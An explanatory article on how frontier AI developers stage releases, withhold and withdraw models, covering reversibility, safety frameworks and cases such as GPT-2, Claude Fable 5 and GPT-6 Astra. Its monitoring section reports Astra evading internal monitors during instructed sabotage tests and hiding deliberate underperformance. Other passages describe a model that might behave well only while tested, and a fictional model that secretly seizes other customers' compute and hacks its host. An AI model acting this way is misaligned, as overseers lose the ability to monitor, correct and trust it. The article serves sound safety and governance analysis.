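# Staged release and withdrawal of frontier AI models under safety uncertainty

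## What staged release and withdrawal mean

Staged release means making an artificial intelligence (AI) model available in steps and deciding before each step whether to take it. A step may add users, switch on further capabilities, loosen safeguards or move from a smaller model to a larger one. Withdrawal means ending or reducing access to a model that people already use. Both are responses to safety uncertainty, in which the developer must decide without knowing whether the model will cause harm, or how much.

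### Frontier models and the ways people reach them

A frontier AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what output it produces for a given input. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day, so the set keeps changing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes frontier AI as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. This generality makes the models harder to judge than most products. The maker of an infusion pump can specify what the pump is for and test it for that, but the same frontier model may draft a contract for one customer and repair a power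 company's software for another.

Most people use the developer's own app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Businesses often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. Cloud companies also resell access. Customers can get Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic itself. In all these cases, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud partner. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download and run on their own hardware, a practice called open weights.

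A developer can reverse a release more fully if it hosts the model than if it publishes the weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares hosted access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The owner can cancel the card, and a hosting developer can likewise shut out a user who breaks the rules or remove a capability that proves harmful. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep them, retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and pass copies to others. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that has published the weights of earlier models, has set conditions for publishing those of its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

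### Why testing before release leaves doubt

Developers test models by running them through sets of tasks, called evaluations, and by using red teams, people who try to make the model misbehave. These tests cover only situations that someone thought of, and the public will use the model in many others. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to incidents, explains why tests before release are unlikely to catch every catastrophic risk. The methods are new and the range of uses is vast. Some dangers arise only outside the laboratory, where the model interacts with other software, hostile users and critical infrastructure. Other harms take a long time to build up. A deceptive model might also detect that it was being tested and behave well until the test was over.

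Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay is an early and simple case of users finding a fault. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) recounts how people deliberately sent it offensive phrases until it posted offensive messages of its own. Microsoft removed the bot and apologised.

A model can also become more dangerous after release while its weights stay the same. O'Brien and colleagues give a fictional example in which a company raises its hourly limit on customer requests. Users had been experimenting with programs that let the model work through long tasks by itself, but the old limit stopped those programs a few minutes into each hour. Under the new limit the programs run properly and spread widely, and someone soon uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small nation's government. Testing the model under the old limit could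 easily have missed this danger, because it came from the higher limit combined with software that people outside the company wrote.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is no relevant historical record for estimating the probability of some risks, such as people losing control of an AI system. They also find that developers' thresholds for acceptable risk often lack a safety margin for errors in the tests. Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, conceded part of this when he told British MPs that the company thinks its deployed models are safe but is "learning a lot as we go about how these models are used", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

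### Releasing in steps, holding back and taking away

Suppose a developer finishes a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. It gives the model to the security teams of twenty hospitals, reviews the usage records for a month, and only then decides whether to admit other customers. This is a staged release, and the decision at the end of the month is essential to it. A developer that will keep to its timetable whatever the records contain is only releasing slowly, which gives it time to prepare but no chance to stop. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) defines staged release more loosely, as releasing a system in stages or gradually over a predetermined period, with the intervals used for monitoring and research.

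A staged release can begin inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employees' practical work, and another before it goes to outside users.

Withholding means keeping back a model that has not yet been released. For example, a developer might find in its own trials that a new model keeps deleting files outside the folder it should work in, and decide not to sell it. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, by its own account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the model was not good enough at staying within the scope of what users had authorised. This was withholding rather than withdrawal, despite the word "scrapping" in the headline, because the public had not been using the model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

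A withdrawal takes away access to a model that people already have. For example, a developer might permanently close its voice model to all customers after learning that fraudsters are using it to imitate their victims' relatives. A suspension is a withdrawal that the developer intends to be temporary. A developer might shut down a model because one customer's text has appeared in another's account, and tell everyone to expect the model back once engineers have found the fault. A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one, so customers still have something to use. If an update leads a tutoring model to give instructions that it used to refuse to give, the developer can restore last month's version. O'Brien and colleagues use the term deployment correction for the whole range of restrictions after release, from limits on certain users to full shutdown.

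Routine retirement also ends access to a model, and a customer whose software stops working may not care whether the cause was retirement or a safety withdrawal. A developer might announce in January that it will switch off a two-year-old model in December for a commercial reason, such as a cheaper model that now does the same work. TecAdmin gives 9 November 2027, a year after release, as the earliest date on which Anthropic would retire Claude Fable 5.2. Customers can plan around such a date, whereas the timing of a safety withdrawal depends on what somebody discovers. If a developer with doubts about an old model brings its retirement forward, outsiders may be unable to tell this from a routine retirement, since they may see only the announcement.

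Companies and journalists use "pause" for several different acts. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable systems in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's pause is a case of withholding, while OpenAI's concerned work inside the company. Neither is a suspension in the sense above, which requires that users lose access to a model they already have.

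A single announcement can combine several of these acts. When Google presented Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, it withheld the model from the public for the time being and released it first to a restricted group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is a staged release if the developer uses what it learns from that group to decide about wider release.

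### A weaker model first, or fewer users first

In 2019, "staged release" meant publishing weaker versions of a model before the strongest. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way, and Solaiman and colleagues explained that findings from the smaller models would inform what the company did with the larger ones.

Staged release now usually means that a few users get the model first. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes releasing a model to a small, selected group of customers and then to progressively wider groups. The developer first provides access through a hosted API so that it can easily update or shut down every instance if a problem appears. OpenAI followed this pattern in November 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave a small group of vetted customers access first and planned to extend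 access over the following weeks to everyone it had approved for that tier, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A developer may also host a model first and publish the weights later, but it cannot undo their publication.

The older practice of first releasing a weaker model to everyone provides some evidence of what the whole population of users, including malicious ones, will try. It doesn't show what only the stronger model can do, and if the developer has published the weaker model's weights, it can no longer recall that model. The newer practice of first giving a few people the full-strength model provides evidence about the model the developer means to release, but those people are unlikely to resemble the worst of its eventual users.

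*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that staged release may not reveal every use of a model, and proposes that a neutral third party choose who gets early access. Testers picked by the developer may fear losing that access if they share unflattering results. A neutral third party would help with this, but would do less about the absence of attackers from early testing, since it would not knowingly give them access.

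### Deciding alone and deciding among others

Releasing a model in steps and withdrawing one that people already use both have drawbacks. Staged release delays access for people who would benefit from the model. For example, OpenAI says that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown and serious vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and defenders without such a tool must wait for similar benefits. A developer that withdraws a model loses the profit from it, and may also damage its own reputation, breach contracts and lose customers. These additional losses make up the withdrawal cost.

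One way to analyze staged release and withdrawal is to treat the developer as a single decision-maker who can learn before committing. Someone who moves to an unfamiliar town may rent for a year before buying a house. They don't get the rent back, but they learn whether the street floods, and they can leave more cheaply than an owner could. Option value is the extra value a choice has because it lets someone decide later with better information. Renting has no option value for someone who would buy the same house regardless of what they learned that year.

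OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model follows this logic. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company had earlier judged that the model might reach a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. After more evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra did reach that level and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Waiting for the results was useful because they affected the terms of release.

The reversibility of a release is the share of future harm that withdrawing the model would prevent. A developer that hosts a model can withdraw it later, though doing so has drawbacks. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer recall them. The more reversible the release, the safer it is to release a model and learn from its use.

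Rivals, attackers and customers react to a developer's plans, whereas the town does not react to the tenant's. Game theory studies situations like the developer's, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. For example, two grocers on the same street might both want Sundays off. If both close, neither loses business, because people shop on Saturday instead. If only one opens, it takes enough customers from the other to make up for the lost day of rest. Each therefore does better by opening, whatever the other does, so both work on Sundays for about the same weekly trade as if both had closed.

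The grocers are in an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than another outcome would. Here both grocers lose their Sundays, and both would be better off under a rule that closed both shops that day.

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities and cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues had already warned that a company that pulls a model from the market for safety reasons may fall behind competitors that care less about safety. A developer may even release a model earlier than it otherwise would to preempt a rival. A company's complaint that caution puts it at a disadvantage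 is weak evidence of how large the disadvantage is, because the company also stands to gain from rules that bind its rivals.

A developer that gives a new model to defenders first opens a defensive window, a period in which they have the model and attackers do not. Attackers who foresee the window may hurry to use the flaws they already know. Customers who expect sudden withdrawals may also act early by building on a rival's product from the start, so the developer can lose business even if it never withdraws a model.

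## How developers stage a release

A developer planning a staged release has to decide who may use the model, which capabilities they get, which safeguards apply to them, how much they may use it, and whether anyone may download the weights. It can make most of these decisions separately. For example, a company could give every subscriber a new model for writing and programming on launch day, but let only fifty security firms use it to attack test networks.

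### What a developer can vary

The simplest way to start small is to limit who gets the model. Through its Daybreak programme, OpenAI gives vetted defenders of computer systems special access to its models. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval around the start of September 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. A developer might choose early users because it trusts them, they will report problems well, or they have the most to gain from a head start. These reasons can favour different users. A rural hospital, for example, may badly need to find the flaws in its own software but have nobody with time to write up how the model behaves.

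A developer can also limit what a model can do at launch by delaying access to fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own data, and to scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Fine-tuning a hosted model is easy to withhold because it happens on the developer's servers. Scaffolding is harder to withhold because customers with API access can write their own. The developer can still keep its best scaffolding private, offer the model only through its own app, or set limits that make long runs impractical.

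A developer can give two groups the same model with different safeguards. A common safeguard is a classifier, a program that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), trusted users can get exemptions from the classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. A vaccine laboratory might need one to ask about a virus.

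Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes Daybreak's two tiers. The Blue tier offers general-purpose models adapted for defensive work, and the Red tier offers models trained specifically to find flaws and test ways of exploiting them. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives OpenAI's figures for how often its models complied with requests typical of defenders' work. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most advanced general model, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0%. TechRadar could not verify these numbers. If they are right, nearly all of the extra access for these requests came with the Red tier.

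Usage limits make a release smaller without shutting anyone out. A cap of a hundred requests an hour will not bother someone drafting letters, but it will slow down an attacker who wants to search thousands of programs for flaws. The attacker may open more accounts, so a cap works better when the developer also checks who its customers are.

Publishing the weights undermines all these controls. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), releasing the weights of an existing model calls for a new assessment if the old one no longer reasonably applies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) permits open release when the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

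Structured access, which Shevlane compares to a keycard, means controlling how people interact with a model instead of handing it over. Staged release is a sequence of decisions about whether to go further. A developer can use structured access without staging by keeping the same restrictions for years, or stage a release without structured access by publishing the weights of a small model and later those of a larger one. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends both as ways to reduce risk, and advises developers to decide explicitly, before each major stage of development or deployment, whether to proceed.

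### From capability tests to sign-off

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which sets out which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve developers, including these three.

The decision to release a model begins with capability tests. OpenAI's evaluators test a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best scaffolding available, to learn what a determined attacker could get it to do. They run automated tests on every model the framework covers and add slower expert studies where they need more evidence. OpenAI treats each round's results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since someone may later find a better way to elicit them.

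OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show why a good score can be hard to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the test material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unreported flaws during the test.

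Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, but makes an exception for low-risk deployments, such as a release to a few trusted testers. The company's governance function must first judge the remaining risk acceptable. A restricted release can therefore come before the tests that would show how restricted it should be. This is reasonable if the testers are few and careful, but it relies on a risk estimate made without the full assessment.

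The developer next compares the results with its thresholds. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A High model removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. A model is Critical if it can produce working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) for many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at either level, and also during development for a Critical model.

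Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and defines its Critical Capability Levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. In April 2026 it added lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. It also sets alert thresholds meant to give warning that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

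One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in great detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety. This approach leaves room for better methods, but Anthropic concedes that companies may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment.

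All three frameworks therefore depend on judgement even where they name a threshold. Two experts could agree on all of Astra's test scores and still disagree about whether it can attack "many" well-protected systems. OpenAI took more than three weeks to settle Astra's rating. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August and reached its conclusion on 1 September.

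Developers choose safeguards based on the threshold. OpenAI separately considers the harm a malicious user could do with the model and the harm the model could do by acting against its instructions. For malicious users, the company can argue that the model will not give dangerous help, that monitors will catch the user in time, or that the people with access will not misuse the model. The last argument becomes weaker as the developer gives more people access. Once a model is public, the developer has to rely almost entirely on refusals and monitoring. An early stage with limited access is useful partly because it gives the developer time to strengthen both.

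Sign-off comes next. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose different conditions, which might include a smaller group of users. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Google DeepMind, a model with critical capabilities needs a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release.

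Critics of OpenAI and Google DeepMind object to how much company insiders decide. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse must provide. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new capability levels but criticises the reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. These objections are serious because the people who decide whether the evidence is good enough work for a company that profits from release. Anthropic aims to have independent outsiders review its published risk reports, which would help if the reviewers see enough of the evidence.

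Astra tested OpenAI's rules for Critical models. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any of the company's models reached that level. The update was still only planned when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. By then, OpenAI had paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls and continued the work that met them. Two weeks later, it judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI accepted delays and extra expense because of the threshold, but it worked out what the threshold required only once it had a model that might have crossed it.

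### Monitoring and the next step

After launch, the developer monitors how people use the model and how the model behaves. In August 2026, OpenAI described the monitoring system it uses internally. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and they pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. It runs a similar system on customers' use of Astra whenever the model uses tools.

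A month without incidents is good evidence of safety only if the monitors would have detected a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. It could also hide that it was deliberately doing badly on a test. These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol did. Even so, they are a reason to put less weight on an early release stage without incidents.

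The frameworks give little guidance on how long such a stage should last. The main text of OpenAI's framework sets no length for any stage. Google DeepMind bases its decision about misuse on considerations such as how well the safeguards work, how wide the deployment is, what other public models can do and how often related incidents have occurred, but it does not list how long a model has been in limited use. Under Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the protections depend on what the model can do, and the thresholds do not mention a trial period.

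Developers have a good reason not to fix in advance how long a stage will last, since they cannot predict when they will have the information they need. But a developer that has not said beforehand what would justify widening access can do so when the business needs revenue and then describe the evidence as sufficient. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the decision was based on evidence or revenue. A developer could avoid this by publishing beforehand the evidence it would require, such as a certain amount of monitored use without anyone getting past the safeguards.

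A developer is likely to discover a rare fault sooner if it releases a model to a larger group of customers. Suppose each customer has a 1 in 1,000 chance per month of encountering a certain dangerous fault, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* customers encounters it in a month is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 5% for 50 customers, so the developer would probably see nothing, and about 86% for 2,000. The group of 50 would need 40 months to provide as much evidence as the larger group provides in one.

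Differences between customers can help the developer find faults. Fifty security firms will try far more attacks than fifty typical offices, so they may quickly find a fault in the cyber safeguards. They would be much slower to discover that the model gives bad advice to distressed teenagers. The right size and length for a stage therefore depend on which danger the developer is worried about.

### Four releases

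OpenAI published the weights of its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and ending with 1.5 billion. It feared people would use the model to produce deceptive text on a large scale. Four outside research groups worked with OpenAI to study misuse, detection and bias.

OpenAI reported some useful findings from the nine months with the last release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions. The three largest scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, so doubling the model's size in the final step made its text only slightly more convincing. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company thought too low for a detector to be used alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but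 this is weak support for staging, because misuse might have been rare even if the company had published everything in February. Solaiman and colleagues also knew of outside groups that had built similar models in the meantime, so the delay became less effective at limiting access to such models as the year went on.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, after a data leak revealed its existence in March. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company considered models of this class too dangerous for general release because they could find security weaknesses. Anthropic gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, Glasswing had roughly 50 vetted partners by June and had found more than 10,000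 possible vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

On 9 June, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to businesses and paying subscribers. Its partners received Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying architecture but lacks the restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. When a Fable 5 user asks about a high-risk subject in these fields or in chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic therefore staged the release by both user and safeguard, giving the public nearly all of the model's general ability and its partners the dangerous capabilities as well. It also began keeping data from both new models for 30 days for safety monitoring.

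Anthropic's head of product management for research, Dianne Na Penn, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had more confidence in its safeguards. Anthropic had tested its classifiers extensively against attempts to get around them. In its early data, the older model took over in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure indicates how rarely the safeguards inconvenience customers but gives little information about how reliably they stop attackers, a question The Next Web noted Anthropic had not fully addressed. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to move quickly. It had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public about a week earlier, and Fable 5 cost twice as much to use as Opus 4.8. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 soon after launch, following government intervention.

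OpenAI first released **GPT-5.6** as a limited preview at the US government's request, according to a third-hand account. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* quotes an article in The Verge, which relays a report by The Information of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff. By this account, a small group of business customers would get the model, with the Trump administration approving each one individually. The account doesn't give the number of customers. The preview came after Fable 5's release in June and before August, when Daybreak partners were already getting GPT-5.6 Sol.

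The government was not a neutral judge in this case, even though its control over access might seem to answer the complaint that companies judge their own models. The essay raises the concern that officials could use such a pause to influence models' answers about politics, and also that a reputation for danger is good marketing for the companies. It offers no evidence that either happened here, but it makes a fair point that a government's approval is reassuring only if people know what the government is checking for.

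OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages inside the company before giving it to customers. The model first had to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI then allowed restricted use, followed by wider use by employees. The company says this experience shaped the safeguards for the public version, including monitoring of customers' use.

Two days before launch, OpenAI would not say when the broad version would arrive, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). On 3 September it gave Astra to a limited set of organisations. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get it first so that they could address vulnerabilities. OpenAI announced that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would follow "over the coming days" (quoted in Willison's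 *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). This stage was far shorter than the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. A business could hardly find and repair many flaws in its software in a few days, though that may be long enough to discover that a service crashes under load.

OpenAI was more cautious with Astra's strongest cyber functions. It first limited them to what it called a small group of alpha testers, and planned to extend them later through Daybreak Blue. It announced this on 1 September without giving the group's size or a date for the extension. It also expected the public version's safeguards to block more legitimate work than it ultimately wanted, and planned to adjust them over time. On launch day it committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training and support in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. This could bring in defenders who could not otherwise afford to take part,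 such as small water companies.

### Do small improvements need stages?

There is a reasonable case that staging is often unnecessary. Most new models are only slightly more capable than those already on the market. If a criminal can get nearly the same help from last month's model, withholding the new one for six weeks does little to stop him and makes everyone else wait. A developer that tests thoroughly, leaves a safety margin, blocks attempts to get around its safeguards and monitors use may also learn little from a limited release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that small-scale misuse of a hosted model will probably be discovered before large-scale misuse, and that the developer can then take the model down.

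This argument is weaker for models that are much better than their predecessors. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a significant jump over Opus 4.8, and OpenAI found that Astra could do things in cybersecurity that GPT-5.6 Sol could not. How people used the previous model is then no guide to what they will do with the new one. Developers also can't yet claim to do everything else well. In OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra still complied with 8.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, down from 41% for Sol. OpenAI has further safeguards outside the model, but a determined attacker can try many times.

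A series of small improvements may also add up to a large jump in capability, and a developer that compared each model only with the one before would never see a reason to stage a release. Google DeepMind guards against this when deciding whether a new version needs a full assessment. It compares the version with the last one that was fully assessed, rather than the last one released, so small differences can accumulate until they trigger a new assessment. A developer could use the same comparison to decide which releases to stage.

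Releasing open weights requires caution even when the improvement is smaller, because the developer cannot recall them. Offering the model through an API first therefore makes sense, unless people can already download something just as dangerous. In that case the sceptic's argument applies to open weights too, because withholding the new model would deprive an attacker of little.

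## What withdrawing a model can undo

A developer can usually shut off a hosted model within about a day, but the harm it enabled may continue. A swindler who used the model to write a convincing letter, for example, can keep mailing copies. To judge how useful the power to withdraw is, a developer has to estimate how much harm withdrawal would stop.

### Measuring reversibility

Reversibility, written *r*, is the share of future harm that withdrawal would prevent. Let H₀ stand for the harm the developer expects from today onwards if the model stays available, and H₁ for the harm it expects if it withdraws the model today. Then:

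r = (H₀ − H₁) / H₀

Suppose fraudsters use a voice model to imitate their victims' relatives. The developer expects 100 more frauds over the coming year if it leaves the model running. If it shuts the model down, it expects 30, because some fraudsters have already made the recordings they need. Reversibility is then (100 − 30) / 100, or 0.7.

The formula excludes harm that has already happened, since withdrawal can't change it. A model that has caused a disaster may still have an r of 1 if withdrawing it would end all the remaining danger. The formula also excludes harm caused by the shutdown itself, for example to a clinic whose booking system stops working, and the developer has to weigh that separately. In practice r is a rough estimate, because nobody can observe what happens both with and without withdrawal. A model can have a high r for one danger and a low r for another.

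### What lowers reversibility

Withdrawing a model does not remove copies of its weights that people have already downloaded. A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose control of them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that outsiders might steal the weights or reverse-engineer the model. Some developers also give the weights to business partners, and a withdrawal then works only if the partners switch off their copies too. The developer should therefore require partners to carry out its decisions.

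Outputs already in circulation also survive a model's withdrawal. If a user has obtained and shared the design of a dangerous pathogen, closing that user's account will not contain the design. Restricting the model is still worthwhile, because the next person might ask for a different pathogen. Since withdrawal cannot recall outputs, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that some safeguards should act automatically. A filter, for example, can block a dangerous answer before it reaches the user.

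Similarly, an attacker who has used a model to find twenty flaws in a hospital's software keeps the list after losing access to the model. The danger remains until the software's maker repairs the flaws, and withdrawal could delay the repair if the maker was using the same model to find and fix them. Withdrawal therefore does little about flaws that attackers have already found and more about those they have yet to look for.

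A competitor can also train its own model on a model's answers (distillation). The copy may be weaker than the original, but it stays on the market after the original is withdrawn. Users can also switch to a rival model developed independently of the withdrawn one, which lowers r in the same way.

Finally, people build systems around a model, and some of these can outlive it. A program that lets a model carry out long cyberattacks by itself may work nearly as well once its owner has connected it to another model. Other systems are legitimate businesses that would break without the model, which makes the developer reluctant to withdraw it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours, and that Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made up facts, after three days. Few other companies could have come to rely on either that quickly. A developer with thousands of dependent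 customers may exempt the most important ones from a shutdown, but every exemption gives attackers a possible way to reach the model. In one of the fictional cases in *Deployment Corrections*, a company decides against keeping its model open to approved customers because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

Most of these obstacles grow while the model is in use, so a withdrawal is likely to prevent less harm the longer a developer takes to notice a problem.

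### Three hard cases

Assigning open weights an r of zero and hosted models an r of one oversimplifies both cases.

Once a model's weights are public, withdrawing it can undo almost none of the harm that one person can do alone, and somewhat more of the harm that requires many computers. Someone with one copy of a small model can write scam letters at home, and the developer can't stop him. Running thousands of copies of a large model takes a data centre, and O'Brien and colleagues observe that most large-scale AI deployment happens on machines owned by cloud companies. If those companies refused to run the model, some large-scale misuse would stop. The developer can also take down its own download page, which would keep the weights from people who don't know where else to look.

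Hosting a model lets its developer cut off access, but this prevents harm only while people still need access to cause it. Suppose that 50 people would use a hosted chemistry model to get instructions for a poison, and that each would do the same amount of harm. On launch day none of them has the instructions, so r is 1. A month later 45 of them have saved the instructions. Shutting the model down then would stop only the other five, so r has fallen to 0.1, even though the developer has kept full control of the model throughout.

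The effects of a model that people use only for conversation can outlast its withdrawal, even though such a model seems the most reversible because users take away nothing they could use again. A man whom a chatbot has persuaded to stop taking his medicine may not start again when the chatbot disappears. Such harm can also build up slowly. Ziosi and colleagues describe a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 and whose many chats with ChatGPT over several months contained harmful advice. Tests that look at one short conversation at a time are poorly suited to finding such a pattern. Reversibility is high if the developer acts early, because most of the harm lies in conversations that have not yet taken place, but it is lower for users whose beliefs or habits have already changed.

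### From small limits to shutdown

A developer that finds a problem has more choices than leaving the model up or taking it down. O'Brien and colleagues sort deployment corrections into five groups:

- **Limits on users.** The developer blocks people it suspects of misuse, or admits only those on an approved list.
- **Limits on frequency.** It caps the number of requests per hour, or the number of users or applications.
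- **Limits on capabilities.** It filters answers, switches off fine-tuning, or shortens the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at once.
- **Limits on use cases.** It forbids high-stakes uses such as self-driving cars, or stops the model from browsing the web and operating other software.
- **Shutdown.** It removes the model from the market, cuts the power to the machines that run it, or destroys the model and its data.

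A developer can combine these measures. It might let outside auditors keep fine-tuning the model while ending fine-tuning for everyone else. The right choice depends on the danger. A cap on requests hampers large-scale misuse but does little to stop someone who needs a single answer about a pathogen.

Shutting down a model can break customers' software and drive them to competitors, and it may cost lives where the software supports something vital. A developer that could only choose between full access and none might therefore wait for proof of serious danger before acting. With a range of milder measures available, it can act on a suspicion. O'Brien and colleagues propose a low threshold for gentle measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown, so that a false alarm does less damage.

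Even a graded response works only if the company has prepared for it. In another fictional case, a model secretly takes over other customers' requests at one in the morning to get more computing power. Users get strange answers and mark many of them unsatisfactory. When the share of answers marked unsatisfactory passes 3%, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential customers, who continue to get strange answers. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that somebody has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, but the company's plan lets the team's leader order an emergency shutdown without waking him. She does, and the team learns afterwards that the model was the hacker.

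To respond this way, a developer must decide in advance which events should trigger a correction, which corrections happen automatically and who can order the rest. O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to train staff on the plan and to agree on fallbacks with customers whose work is critical to safety. A fallback might be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. Contracts should permit corrections and make exceptions for them in any guarantee of continuous service. Otherwise, the developer may feel pressure to restore a dangerous model. If a model has shown it can cause a catastrophe, the developer should meet an extremely high bar before restoring it, ideally with outsiders helping to test the repair.

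*Deployment Corrections* deals mostly with how a company should organise itself. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, see much more to explore on the engineering side, including how to shut down a model without severely disrupting the services that depend on it. They also point out that researchers cannot repeat an experiment on a model that has changed or is no longer available.

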